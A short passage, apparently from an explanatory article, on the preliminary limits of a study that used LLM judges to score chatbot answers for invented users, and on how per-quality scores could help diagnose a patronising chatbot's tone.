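These results are preliminary. The researchers invented the four main users, and the rewritten problems differed from the originals in length and detail as well as in what they revealed about the user. Six graduate students who checked some of the comparisons agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on the original problems, but their results on the rewritten ones were inconclusive, so the reversal may partly reflect the LLM judges' preferences.

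The method could help with vague results because it replaces a general feeling with a score for each quality. If the patronising chatbot's team had had such scores for users unlike themselves, they might have seen that the tone was the problem. They would still have had to change either the prompt or the model, and keep the other the same, to find out which one caused the tone.
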